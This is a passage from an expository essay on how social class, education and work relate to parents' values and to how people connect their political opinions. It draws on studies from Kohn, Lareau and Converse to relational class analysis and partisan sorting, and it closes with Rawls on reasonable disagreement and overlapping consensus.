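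Kohn knew that education predicted parents' values better than occupation did, but he usually combined the two in one index of class, which made it hard to see how much each contributed. Burger and colleagues cite an analysis of 19 American surveys from 1986 to 2016 that separated them and found that both mattered, but education mattered far more.

Schooling might have this effect for several reasons. Kohn thought it gives people the breadth of mind that self-direction requires. Others have suggested that schools reward pupils for working without supervision, and that pupils come to approve of what earns them good marks. Baker and Barg summarise a darker view from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who argued that highly educated people have absorbed authority so thoroughly that they no longer need a boss to enforce it. On this view, a junior lawyer who stays at her desk until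 midnight without being told to has learned to supervise herself on the firm's behalf, even though she would say that she thinks for herself.

Education's lead in these analyses doesn't refute Kohn, though. Most people finish school before they settle into a job, and a degree is the usual way into loosely supervised work, so education may influence values partly through the jobs it leads to. Surveys also measure education more precisely than work. Respondents can state their highest qualification exactly, but a category like "clerical worker" includes people with very different amounts of freedom in their jobs. When a statistical model has a good measure of schooling and a poor one of work, its estimate of schooling's effect will include some of the effect of work.

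Some of the apparent effect of schooling may also come from values teenagers already held. A sixteen-year-old who dislikes taking things on trust may be more likely to stay on for a degree, and she will leave university valuing independence as much as she did when she arrived.

### What parents do at home

Kohn relied on what parents said, which he acknowledged as a limitation. *Paradoxical Pathways* (Weininger and Lareau, 2009) examined what parents did, using fieldwork that Lareau had directed in the mid-1990s. Her team interviewed the parents of 88 American children aged eight to ten and observed 12 of the families at home, about twenty times each.

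The parents' stated values fitted Kohn's description. Middle-class parents talked about independence and curiosity, and they let their children argue. When Tommy Handlon wanted to use the electric juicer, his mother told him to use the other one. He pointed out that the electric one was already on the counter, and she agreed to let him use it if he rinsed it. Working-class and poor parents gave more orders and fewer reasons. Katie Brindle's mother took away Katie's birthday money until they could go to the shop together. When Katie kept asking why, her mother answered, "Because I said so and I'm your mother."

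But the children's days did not match what their parents valued. Tommy's sister Melanie had piano, flute, choir, Brownies and a part in the church's Christmas play, where adults told the children where to stand and how loudly to clap. Her mother reminded her how upset she had been the year before, when everyone else played softball and she had no one to play with. She then told Melanie the choice was hers, and Melanie agreed to play. Katie came home from school, made a snack and did what she liked. She put on dance shows for her relatives, who left the planning to her. Middle-class children had taken part in an average of 5.8 organised activities, compared with 3.3 for working-class children and 2.8 for poor children.

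Melanie's parents valued independence but controlled much of her time, while Katie's mother expected obedience but left her largely to herself. Weininger and Lareau conclude that one cannot infer parents' conduct from their values. Their interviews suggest how the middle-class parents reconciled valuing independence with controlling a child's time. One father said that exposing a child to many experiences, under a watchful eye, would help her see more options later. He was using adult control to prepare a child to make choices. Katie had wanted ballet lessons that her family could not afford, so her free afternoons do not show that her mother prized autonomy.

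A newer study found the classes harder to tell apart. In *Social Class Differences in Parenting?*, Golann, Kozlowski and Brennan (2026) used cameras that ran for two weeks between 2017 and 2019 in the homes of New Jersey families with a child aged two to five. They studied a week of meals and snacks in six working-class and six middle-class families, judging whether parents catered to the child's tastes, whether they let the child push back, how they talked to the child and how far they planned meals. Half the families followed their own class's pattern throughout, as did half of another eight families that the researchers used as a check.

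Class doesn't always predict whether parents negotiate with their children. In one working-class home, three-year-old Jada refused her oatmeal, fetched a bag of popcorn and was allowed to have it after one bite of oatmeal. In a professional home, Charlie begged repeatedly for a peach, and his mother said no every time. Mixed class backgrounds don't explain why some working-class families negotiated, because all but one of the parents in those families reported growing up working class. Golann and colleagues suggest that online advice has spread middle-class parenting methods, and that some middle-class parents have grown wary of raising entitled children.

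The researchers called a family traditional only if all four judgements matched its class. Of the 48 individual judgements, 30 matched, 13 went the other way and 5 were mixed. Judgements about planning matched class in 11 of the 12 families, but those about letting a child push back, which is closest to Kohn's contrast, went against class in five.

Kohn was describing averages, so five exceptions among twelve families would not have surprised him. If working-class parents expected more deference than middle-class parents by half a standard deviation, and both distributions were bell-shaped, about 40 per cent of the families in each class would still fall on the other class's side of the midpoint between the two averages. Golann and colleagues call their patterns "suggestive, not definitive", and they could not estimate how common blending is from twelve families picked for variety. They also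 observed conduct, which can differ from values. A mother who gives in to her child over oatmeal may still value obedience very much.

### Money and the people around you

Jobs also bring in money, which helps people feel secure. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that security makes people put autonomy and self-expression first. On their view, university students value independence partly because so many of them grew up comfortably. A family with no savings has good reason to want a careful child, since an arrest or a broken window can cost it a month's rent.

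Baker and Barg's figures give this idea little support. Once they allowed for class, education and other factors, families on £33,000 to £55,000 a year were somewhat less likely than those on £3,300 to £11,000 to rank obedience above independent thinking. But neither the richest nor the very poorest families differed clearly from that low-income group. Lone parents, who have only one wage to rely on, were less likely than couples to put obedience first. However, a year's income is a poor measure of how safe people feel, and it doesn't measure how safe they felt as children, when Inglehart and Welzel think the effect is strongest.

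Changes over time pose a problem for both the insecurity theory and Kohn's. Alwin (1989), in *Changes in Qualities Valued in Children in the United States*, found that Americans came to value obedience in children less and self-direction more between 1964 and 1984. A later study by the psychologist Rebecca Ryan and her colleagues compared parents at the top, middle and bottom of the income and education scales from 1986 to 2016. According to Georgetown University's *Data from 30-Year Study Examines Values of Parents from Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, poorer parents became less likely to put obedience first and richer parents less likely to put independent thinking first. Both groups came to value hard work more, and their values became more alike.

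Ryan notes that incomes became less stable over this period at every level of education. If insecurity made parents want obedience, poorer parents should have wanted more of it. She suggests instead that parents everywhere came to see a degree as essential and valued the quality that would earn one. If so, parents are responding to the job they hope their child will get, and their own job matters less than Kohn thought. The two explanations predict the same values for a packer in 1964 who expected his son to become a packer, but different values for a packer today who expects his daughter to go to college.

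Some psychologists regard social class as a culture whose norms outlast the circumstances that produced them. When a child is ill, a parent with little money may ask a sister for help, while a richer parent pays a babysitter. Over time, on this theory, working-class communities come to prize interdependence (closeness and mutual reliance), and middle-class communities come to prize independence. People then learn the local norm whatever they earn, so a plumber who has become rich may still follow the norms of the working-class neighborhood he grew up in.

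Fendinger, Lou and Knowles, in *Looking for social class in all the wrong places*, point out that ordinary correlations can hide a cultural difference of this kind. For example, two equally large groups might differ by 0.8 standard deviations in both income and interdependence, with the richer group less interdependent and no link between the two measures inside either group. Each group's average lies 0.4 from the overall average on both measures, in opposite directions, so the covariance is −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16. The variance of each measure is 1 within the groups plus 0.16 between them. The correlation is −0.16 / 1.16, or about −0.14, even though the groups are far apart. By the same arithmetic, the correlation of −0.09 between education and concern for authority could come from two groups about 0.6 standard deviations apart on both.

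Fendinger and colleagues looked for hidden groups in three American data sets covering 30,332 people. They measured interdependence by how many of people's Facebook friends in an area knew one another, whether people had someone to turn to for help, and how far they could rely on family and friends. The simple correlations between these measures and income were −0.13, −0.02 and 0.13, with no apparent pattern. But when they searched statistically for types of people, they found in every data set a working-class group that was more interdependent than the middle and upper classes.

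That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the search used interdependence to form the groups, so it was likely to find groups that differed in it. The poorest people also fit the theory badly. In the second data set they were slightly less interdependent than the middle and upper classes (0.75 against 0.79), although they needed help most. In the Facebook data, the two groups with the most tightly knit networks seldom lived in cities, while nearly half of the other two did, so living in small towns may explain much of the apparent class difference. None of the three measures recorded what people valued, and someone may rely on her sister every week while wishing she didn't have to.

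The contrast between independent and interdependent classes may be too simple. In *The Workings of Class*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in Manhattan and Queens found individualism in both classes. For upper-middle-class people it meant expressing their own feelings and ideas, while for working-class people it meant self-reliance. The two classes may therefore interpret survey questions about independence differently.

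### Do jobs change people, or do people choose jobs?

Selection means that people end up in jobs that suit the values they already have, while socialisation, in this debate, means that the job changes their values. Kohn's account relies on both, since work shapes the parents' values, but their children then get self-directed jobs partly because they already value self-direction. If the children's values influence which jobs they get, the parents' values may also have influenced which jobs they got.

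Burger and colleagues tested Kohn's chain across two generations, which nobody had done before. They used a study that began in 1988 with 1,139 fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds in St Paul, Minnesota. Parents reported how often they had to solve new problems at work, how much control they had over their time and how free they were to make decisions. The children answered the same questions about their own jobs at 37 or 38. They found that parents with self-directed work tended to have children who also had it, and that intrinsic work values linked the two. Those values also predicted how far the children went in education.

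This is good evidence that an emphasis on self-direction runs in families and helps sort people into jobs. It is weaker evidence for the first step, that the parents' work shaped their values, because the parents reported on both within a few years, long after most had chosen an occupation. The study measured what people wanted from their own jobs, not whether they wanted obedient or independent children. By 2011, 62 per cent of the original children remained in the study.

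Parents also pass on genes. If a liking for autonomy is partly heritable, a self-directed mother could have a self-directed son without teaching him anything, and Burger and colleagues' results would look much the same. Children influence their parents too. Baker and Barg found that parents were more likely to rank obedience above independent thinking when their three-year-old had more behavioural problems. Ten extra points on a 32-point scale of difficulties raised the odds by about a quarter.

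Researchers can't separate these explanations by surveying people once, however many other factors they account for, because they can't tell what came first. Following people over time is better. Kohn and his colleagues questioned some of their men again years later and tested whether a man's job predicted changes in his outlook and whether his outlook predicted changes in his job. Weininger and Lareau report that the results strongly supported the view that class affects psychology through work. But a third factor can still distort the results. If a man took evening classes between two interviews, he might come back with a freer job and a new outlook, and researchers would credit the job with a change the classes had caused. Observing families at home can show how parents put a value into practice, but not how the same parents would behave if they had other jobs.

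To show causation, researchers need something that changes one part of social position without changing the others. For inherited traits, they need families in which the effects of genes and upbringing can be separated.

| Suspected cause | Whom to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at work | Teams in one firm, some of which get more say over their tasks by lottery | Members of those teams come to value self-direction more |
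| Schooling | People born just before and just after a law raised the school-leaving age | Those who had to stay longer value self-direction more |
| Insecurity | Families that did and did not receive a cash grant by lottery | Families with the grant put less weight on obedience |
| Class culture | Families that did and did not win a lottery to move to a richer area | Values drift towards the new neighbours' while job and income stay the same |
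| Selection | School-leavers who later enter different jobs | Their values differ before they start work |
| Inherited traits | Adopted children and the parents who raised them | They resemble those parents less than biological children do |

These causes can operate together, so evidence for one would not rule out the others. The comparison of school-leavers could show that values differ before people start work, but not that those values led them to their jobs, since schooling or family contacts might explain both the values and the jobs. The work lottery is the most direct test of Kohn's explanation, but it would have to run for a long time because he thought people learned from years of doing a job. A six-month trial that changed nobody's values would be only weak evidence against him.

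Comparing countries is more practical, though less conclusive. *Same class, different work conditions* (Paskov, 2025) used data on more than 200,000 employees in 26 European nations and found that autonomy and authority within the same occupational class vary widely between countries, especially in the working class. If Kohn was right, the gap in values between working-class and middle-class parents should be narrowest where their jobs differ least in autonomy. The gap should instead follow differences in education if schooling is the main cause, regardless of how much autonomy jobs allow.

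## Do people who endorse the same values mean and connect them in the same way?

A packer and an electrician may both say in an interview that independence matters to them, but the interviewer can't tell from this what each man counts as independence or what else he thinks follows from valuing it. Political scientists met this problem when they asked Americans about democracy. Nearly everyone endorsed its principles, but far fewer applied them to particular cases. Mann later found the same contrast between abstract and concrete questions in his review of class attitudes. Scholars still disagree about the reason. Some people may not notice that a principle covers a particular case, while others may notice but care more about something else.

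### Principles and cases

Political theorists of the 1950s often wrote that a democracy can't survive unless its citizens agree on basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested for this agreement among a random one per cent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both are university towns, so the sample was unusually well educated, which made it more likely to support the theorists. Five statements expressed the principles in general terms, such as that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent of the voters agreed with each.

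Prothro and Grigg then derived ten specific statements from the same principles. For example, a voter who thinks every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy should also think that people who pay no taxes may vote in a referendum about spending them. None of the ten statements reached 90 per cent agreement. On six, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity, including on whether someone may give a speech against religion and whether a Communist may run for mayor. Majorities contradicted the general principles on four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee.

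Education divided the voters more than income or town did. On every specific statement, people with more schooling answered more consistently, and this held when Prothro and Grigg compared people in the same town or with similar incomes. But the educated voters were still far from applying the principles in every case. About 76 per cent of them in Ann Arbor and 82 per cent in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote on how to spend taxes.

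Herbert McClosky made a similar comparison between politically active people and the general public in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964). He surveyed about 3,000 delegates and alternates to the party conventions of 1956 and about 1,500 members of the general public. About 89 per cent of each group said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views. Yet half of the public thought that a book with wrong political views did not deserve to be published, compared with 18 per cent of the delegates. Delegates also differ from other citizens in other ways, such as schooling, so the comparison can't show that taking part in politics teaches people to apply principles.

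Prothro and Grigg thought that schooling teaches people what their principles imply. They noted in support that educated voters were the most opposed to restricting the vote to well-informed people, although they were the least likely to lose the vote under such a rule.

But the specific statements also introduce a second value. The general statement that minorities should be free to criticise gives people nothing to weigh against that freedom. The statement about a Communist speaker brings in security, and the one about a taxpayers' referendum brings in the idea that those who pay for something should decide on it. Prothro and Grigg inferred that the voters who would silence Communists were expressing hostility to Communism, not to free speech in general. If so, the general statements measured whether people endorse free speech, and the specific ones measured how much of it they would give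 up for something else.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Philip Converse, an American political scientist, describes one in which a researcher named McGuire scattered logically connected statements through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody mentioned the connections, but when the students answered the same questions a week later, their answers were more consistent. Apparently, thinking about related ideas at about the same time was enough to make some students adjust their answers. An interviewer could likewise ask about the principle of free speech alongside the case of the Communist speaker. A voter who had missed the connection would probably change one of his answers, while a voter who puts security first would see the conflict and keep both.

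People's answers about specific cases do not always predict their conduct better than their answers about general principles. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent of the voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that the people with the least democratic opinions are the least likely to act on them.

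### What comes to mind

Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, asked why social groups seem so different to one another when they answer questions about values so similarly. They may associate different concrete acts with the same value. Turkish people, for example, value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between the sexes less. In most European countries, people who care more about equality also care more about equality between the sexes, but in Turkey the association is slightly negative.

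In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value would matter. The study covered 23 values, and about 35 people in each country responded to each one. The researchers found seven examples that at least half of the respondents in Brazil had mentioned, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India.

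Some contrasts between countries were large. As an example of protecting the environment, 62 per cent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians. For creativity, 57 per cent of the British mentioned art, against 6 per cent of the Indians. Brazilians often described wealth as a good family life, which puts it close to family security, and took social power to mean social responsibility. But the Indian students answered in English and gave low-quality responses, so the contrasts with India are weak evidence. The more reliable finding is that people within each country gave very different examples. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people seldom discuss what their values mean, so they have few chances to settle on the same examples.

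In a second study, 427 Brazilians and 250 British students read examples, most of them from the first study, and chose which of six values each one served best, or answered "don't know". The Brazilians clearly favoured the intended value for 94 of 138 examples, and the British for 110 of 137. Most people could therefore recognise examples they would not have thought of themselves, so a Brazilian who associates "protecting the environment" with litter can still understand why a Welsh student mentions switching off the lights.

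Answers from the two countries differed sharply on only five examples. One was living your own life and not following the crowd, which 83 per cent of the British students matched with freedom and 84 per cent of the Brazilians matched with self-discipline. In Schwartz's theory, freedom belongs to self-direction and self-discipline to conformity, which conflict with each other.

Recognising which value an example is meant to illustrate is easier than agreeing with the example. The other values on each list were drawn at random, so a student could match saving water with the environment without thinking that anyone has a duty to save it. The two brothers who disagree about their mother's care would both match a weekly visit to a care home with looking after one's family, even though one of them would call it shirking.

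These results weaken the idea that groups agree on values only because each group has different examples in mind. They don't rule it out for social classes, because the students in all three countries came on average from the upper middle class. The circumstances of a cleaner and a lawyer in Cardiff differ more than those of two students there, and the cleaner may associate "family security" with paying the rent while the lawyer associates it with writing a will.

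### What goes with what

Even people who would give the same examples of each value can differ in which opinions they think belong together. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, called the strength of these connections "constraint". In a group with high constraint, knowing one of a person's opinions makes it easy to predict the others. An American who opposed expanding Social Security in 1960, for instance, probably also opposed nationalising industries.

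One man whom Converse's team interviewed called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men against the rich and he was a working man. But he also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He associated socialism with working men but not with public ownership.

Logic can't explain why most opinions go together. The Shakers, an American sect, dressed plainly and withdrew from worldly affairs, as the Amish do. But the Amish are suspicious of machinery, while the Shakers prized labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine. Converse argued that a few people combine ideas into packages, and that everyone else learns from them which ideas go together. People who read and talk about politics learn the packages, and others pick up fragments.

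He tested this by asking how Americans judged the parties and candidates in 1956. Only 2.5 per cent relied on a broad principle such as the contrast between liberal and conservative, and another 9 per cent mentioned one without depending on it much. The largest group, 42 per cent, judged parties by how they would treat groups such as farmers or workers. Another 24 per cent credited or blamed a party for good or bad times, or cited a single policy. The remaining 22.5 per cent mentioned no policy.

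When Converse's team went back in 1960 and asked what "conservative" and "liberal" meant, 17 per cent of the sample gave a broad explanation and 37 per cent could give none. People who did best on both tests averaged 14.9 years of education, compared with 8.2 for those who did worst on both. They also averaged 3.8 political acts, such as attending a rally or giving money, during the two campaigns, compared with 0.4 for those who did worst.

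People can hold a consistent set of conservative opinions without knowing the word "conservative", so Converse compared the opinions themselves in two samples from 1958, one of candidates for Congress and one of the public. The table gives the average strength of the links between answers, from 0 to 1, ignoring their direction.

| Links between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
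| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Among the candidates, supporters of federal aid to schools tended to favour an active foreign policy. An observer who assumed the same link among the public would have predicted people's views less accurately than one who assumed no link.

Converse concluded that constraint falls as education and involvement in politics fall. The table supports this only indirectly, since it compares politicians with everybody else and does not separate the public by schooling. The figures are also old. The political scientist Wattenberg found that the share of Americans who think about politics in ideological terms later rose far above the level Converse reported, then fell back somewhat. A trait that spread so much within a few decades is unlikely to reflect a fixed limit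 on what less educated people can understand.

### Other ways to organise a set of beliefs

Critics replied that Converse had looked for one kind of organisation and, when he didn't find it, wrongly concluded that people's beliefs were disordered. The political scientist Robert Lane had already interviewed fifteen men in an eastern American city at length for *Political Ideology* (1962). He found that they could give reasons for their views, although few of those reasons came from a party's programme. Lane later objected that a correlation across a whole population shows only the connections that many people share.

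Suppose half of a town thinks generous welfare and strict policing go together, because both protect vulnerable people, while the other half thinks they conflict. If the correlation between support for the two is 0.6 in the first half and −0.6 in the second, and the halves are otherwise alike, the correlation for the whole town is zero. An analyst would conclude that residents do not connect the two issues, although nearly all of them do.

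For *What's Fair?* (1981), Jennifer Hochschild conducted long interviews with 28 rich and poor residents of New Haven, Connecticut. They tended to want equal treatment in the family and in politics but unequal rewards in the economy. A mother who cuts the cake into equal slices, believes in one vote each and thinks a surgeon should earn more than a porter would look inconsistent on a scale of egalitarianism, but she may have a clear idea of where equality should apply. Hochschild also found a good deal of ambivalence, so her interviews don't show that everyone's views follow an underlying system.

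Careless or hurried answers could also explain part of the gap in the table. If half of the variation in each answer is random, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.25. That much error would bring the candidates' figure for domestic issues close to the public's, if the candidates themselves answered with almost no error. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that Americans' opinions look much more stable when many questions on one subject are averaged than when single answers are used. But random error can't explain why some links ran in opposite directions among the public and politicians.

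Lane's objection and Hochschild's interviews do not invalidate Converse's measurements, but they change what we can conclude from them. Low constraint shows that people have not adopted the combinations of opinions that politicians use, but they may still have combinations of their own.

### Agreement without an answer key

An anthropologist studying whether villagers share an understanding of which plants are medicinal has no list of correct answers, and some villagers know more than others. In 1986, A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed the cultural consensus model, which infers how much people know from how often they agree with one another.

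The model makes three assumptions, which Collins (2019), in *Not Another Consensus Analysis*, sets out. Each question has one correct answer in the culture, people answer independently, and a person who does well on some questions will do equally well on the others. Suppose that a person knows a share *D* of the answers and, for the rest, guesses evenly among *L* options. Two people are certain to match when both know the answer, which happens with probability *D*₁*D*₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and the guess will match the other person's answer with probability 1/*L*. The expected share of matching answers is therefore

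*D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

If Vera knows 80 per cent of the answers and Sam knows 50 per cent, the product is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. With four options per question, they should match on 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 55 per cent of the questions. A researcher sees only the 55 per cent but can remove the effect of guessing by calculating (4 × 0.55 − 1)/3 = 0.40.

With a third villager, the researcher can work out how much each person knows. If the same correction gives 0.48 for Vera and Tess and 0.30 for Sam and Tess, the square of the share of answers Vera knows is 0.40 × 0.48/0.30 = 0.64, so she knows 80 per cent. The researcher can then trust Vera's answers more than Sam's without knowing the correct ones. When Romney, Weller and Batchelder applied the model to women in Guatemala, they found that the women agreed much more closely about which illnesses were contagious than about which ones needed "hot"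 or "cold" remedies.

Researchers usually treat answers as coming from a single culture if the strongest common pattern in them is at least three times as strong as the next. This test can miss a serious division. Suppose a town has two equally large classes, each with its own set of answers, which every member knows perfectly. If the two sets coincide on 70 per cent of four-option questions, agreement corrected for guessing is 1 within each class and (4 × 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.6 between them. The strength of the common pattern is then proportional to 1 + 0.6, and that of the contrast between the classes to 1 − 0.6. The ratio is four to one, so the town passes as one culture.

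Collins used methods from this tradition to test whether Americans of different races and classes share the same feelings about everyday concepts. Respondents rate how good, powerful and active something is. In American ratings from 1979, for example, a baby is very good, very powerless and very active. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on white, middle-class college students, on the theory that such people reproduce the culture, and had often attributed other people's differences to individual error. Collins found general agreement, but also some signs that race and class affect the ratings. The study supports the idea of a common core of meaning, but gives less support to surveying only students, because researchers had to survey other people to learn of the agreement.

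The model suits knowledge better than values. A villager who calls a poisonous plant edible is mistaken, but one who puts pleasure above duty may know what the neighbours think and disagree. The model would still give the dissenter a low *D*. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people what most others in their community think, but then they measure knowledge of the shared pattern, not who endorses it.

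### Opponents who think alike

The sociologist Amir Goldberg designed relational class analysis (2011) to find the kind of division Lane's objection describes. It groups people by how each person's answers relate to one another, so two people can be in the same group even if they disagree about everything. In this invented example, three people rate proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

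| | Higher taxes on the rich | Legal abortion | Prayer in state schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Dale | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Marta | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The method takes two questions at a time and compares the gaps between each person's answers. Ruth rates taxes 0.2 above abortion and 0.9 above prayer, so she rates abortion 0.7 above prayer. Dale's gaps are the same size but in the opposite direction. For each pair of questions, two people's score is 1 minus the difference between the sizes of their gaps, made negative if the gaps are in opposite directions. Ruth and Dale average −1 over the three pairs. Ruth and Marta score 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0, which average about −0.13.

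Goldberg's method then ignores the sign, because an exactly reversed pattern of answers shows the same organisation as an exactly matching one. It links Ruth closely with Dale, who opposes her on all three proposals, but hardly at all with Marta, who agrees with her about taxes. Ruth and Dale both think these issues divide people into two camps, although they belong to opposite ones. A computer compares every pair of respondents in this way and looks for clusters of people with strong links.

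Delia Baldassarri and Goldberg applied the method to American election surveys from 1984 to 2004 in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics* (2014). They found three groups. Ideologues, like Ruth and Dale, held consistently liberal or consistently conservative opinions. Alternatives combined conservative moral views with liberal economic ones, as Marta does, or the reverse. Agnostics held opinions that were only weakly related to one another. Income, education and religiosity helped predict which group a person belonged to. For example, a devout woman on a low wage has reasons to favour both prayer in schools and higher taxes on the rich, a combination neither party offers.

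If Baldassarri and Goldberg are right, many Americans who Converse would have said lacked constraint have a coherent outlook that differs from politicians'. *Value Systems in Transformation* (2014) makes a related claim, reporting that European survey data show several value structures within the same societies, where most researchers assume one.

Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey reached a different conclusion in *Belief Network Analysis* (2017). They treated opinions in an American survey from 2000 as a network linked by correlations. The most central opinion is the one that lies on the strongest paths between the others. For example, if calling oneself a conservative correlates at 0.6 with views on taxes and at 0.5 with views on abortion, and nothing else connects those two issues, they should correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

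Boutyline and Vaisey used the map to test the linguist George Lakoff's theory that people's politics grow out of their ideal of the family, with either a strict father or nurturing parents. If he was right, views on raising children should have been near the centre, but they found people's description of themselves as liberal or conservative there instead. They then drew separate maps for 44 groups defined by traits such as education, income and religion. As Converse would have predicted, opinions were more closely linked in some groups than in others, but liberal or conservative identity was central across the groups.

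These two studies draw conclusions about how varied Americans' outlooks are that can't both be right. Their methods may explain part of the conflict. Boutyline and Vaisey's groups each contain a mixture of people, and a minority with reversed links, like Marta, could weaken a group's correlations without changing which opinion is central. Relational class analysis, on the other hand, has to sort everyone into some group, and Boutyline showed with simulated data that a version based on ordinary correlations recovers the true groups more accurately. There is better evidence that strata differ in how tightly they connect their opinions than that they differ in the principle that connects them.

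A map of correlations also doesn't show whether changing a central belief would change the beliefs around it. Converse called this dynamic constraint and distinguished it from static constraint, which correlations do measure. Coppock and Green (2022) looked for dynamic constraint and found it lacking even among political elites, whose opinions do fit together at any one time. They suggest that people are more likely to rebuke elites than non-elites for inconsistency. On that account, elites' opinions match because inconsistency would embarrass them, and other people's opinions may match less because few people object when they are inconsistent.

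### When opinions line up with parties

The way opinions connect can change even when the opinions don't. Suppose 200 voters are divided evenly among the four possible combinations of views on two issues. At first, party membership is unrelated to views on either issue. Then all the voters with liberal views on both issues become Democrats, all those with conservative views on both become Republicans, and the rest keep their party.

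| Higher taxes on the rich | Legal abortion | Voters | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| For | Against | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Against | For | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Against | Against | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Fifty people have changed party, but no one's views have changed. Half of the voters still favour each proposal, and a person's view on abortion still can't be predicted from their view on taxes. But 75 per cent of those who favour higher taxes are now Democrats, compared with 25 per cent of those who oppose them, and the correlation between party and views on each issue has risen from 0 to 0.5. Political scientists call this sorting. The country would seem to have become deeply divided to a Democrat at a party meeting.

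In *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (1996), Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson used surveys from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s to examine four kinds of change separately: whether opinions had spread further apart, whether people had gathered at two extremes, whether opinions had become more closely linked, and whether social groups had moved away from one another. For the most part, none of this had happened. The main exceptions were abortion, on which opinion had polarised, and the growing distance between Republicans and Democrats. Groups defined by age or education had generally not moved apart, even as the parties did.

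*Partisans without Constraint* (2008), by Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman, tracks Americans' opinions from 1972 to 2004. On average, the correlation between party and opinion on an issue rose by about 0.05 per decade, while the correlation between opinions on different issues rose by only about 0.02. They concluded that voters had mostly sorted themselves into the party that fit their views, as in the invented town, without adopting all of its positions. Constraint had grown more among the wealthy, the politically informed and strong partisans, which would widen the gap Converse found between the top and bottom of society.

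Later work suggests that the packages have become more common. Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the analysis to 2016 in *Issue Alignment and Partisanship in the American Public* (2021) and found that the links between issues had tightened considerably after 2004. In *Pluralistic Collapse* (2020), Daniel DellaPosta mapped beliefs from 44 years of surveys and found that clusters of linked opinions had grown to include subjects that were once largely unrelated, a process he compared to an oil spill. Party and ideology explained only part of this spread.

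Neither result requires individual opinions to have become more extreme. If everyone in the invented town with mixed views changed their mind about one issue, with half becoming liberal on both and half conservative on both, the town would still divide evenly on taxes and on abortion. But no one would agree with liberals on one issue and conservatives on the other. A Democrat who wanted to know why anyone opposes higher taxes could no longer ask someone who agrees with her about abortion.

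## Does a widely shared pattern of values have moral authority?

Suppose a survey finds that most people in a country put benevolence first and tradition near the bottom. A minister cites it when she moves a grant from a village's midsummer fair to a food bank. She might mean that a government may fairly act on values most citizens hold, or that the citizens are right to hold them. The first claim is about the legitimate use of power and the second is about moral truth, and a person can accept one without the other. A vegetarian may think that most people are wrong about meat but that parliament is entitled to let butchers trade. Both claims are harder to defend when groups weigh the same values differently. The villagers could reply that they put benevolence first too, but that the fair costs little and means a great deal to them.

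### Why reasonable people weigh values differently

The American philosopher John Rawls thought selfishness and muddled thinking explained only some political disagreement. People who reason honestly with one another still disagree, he argued, because of ordinary obstacles to good judgment, which he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex, and concepts are vague at the edges. People who agree fully about which considerations matter may still disagree about how much each one counts. Experience also shapes how people weigh values, and experiences differ widely in a society with many occupations and social positions.

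The invented groups A and B fit this description, since they rank their values alike but disagree about the hostel. Kohn's workers fit it too. Kohn traced the packer's regard for obedience to his job, and the electrician's trust in his own judgement has the same kind of history. If that history is a reason to discount the packer's value, it is also a reason to discount the electrician's. On Rawls's view, both men may be reasoning as well as anyone can from the lives they have led.

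Rawls thought that the difficulty of reaching agreement on moral questions was compatible with objective values. According to *Burdens of judgment* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, his account of this difficulty is meant to explain why reasonable disagreement persists and to motivate people to accept the limits of public reason. Public reason is the practice of defending basic laws with reasons that other citizens could accept. A person who realises that careful people can weigh values differently from her has reason not to impose her own weighting on them by law.

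Surveys can't establish that a difference is reasonable in this sense. Rawls meant disagreements that would persist among conscientious people after free discussion, but survey respondents rate 21 portraits for an interviewer without discussing them first. Some of the differences between graduates and manual workers might shrink if they heard each other's reasons.

### Agreement on a conclusion

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, described a kind of agreement that could survive such differences. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious and moral doctrines accept the same conception of justice for their society's main institutions, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. For example, a Catholic may support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because it respects people's autonomy, and a utilitarian because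 persecution causes misery.

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that rests on a balance of interests. If two churches tolerate each other only because neither is strong enough to win, the toleration may end when one gains members. Believers who support toleration on moral grounds have a reason to continue it even when their own church grows.

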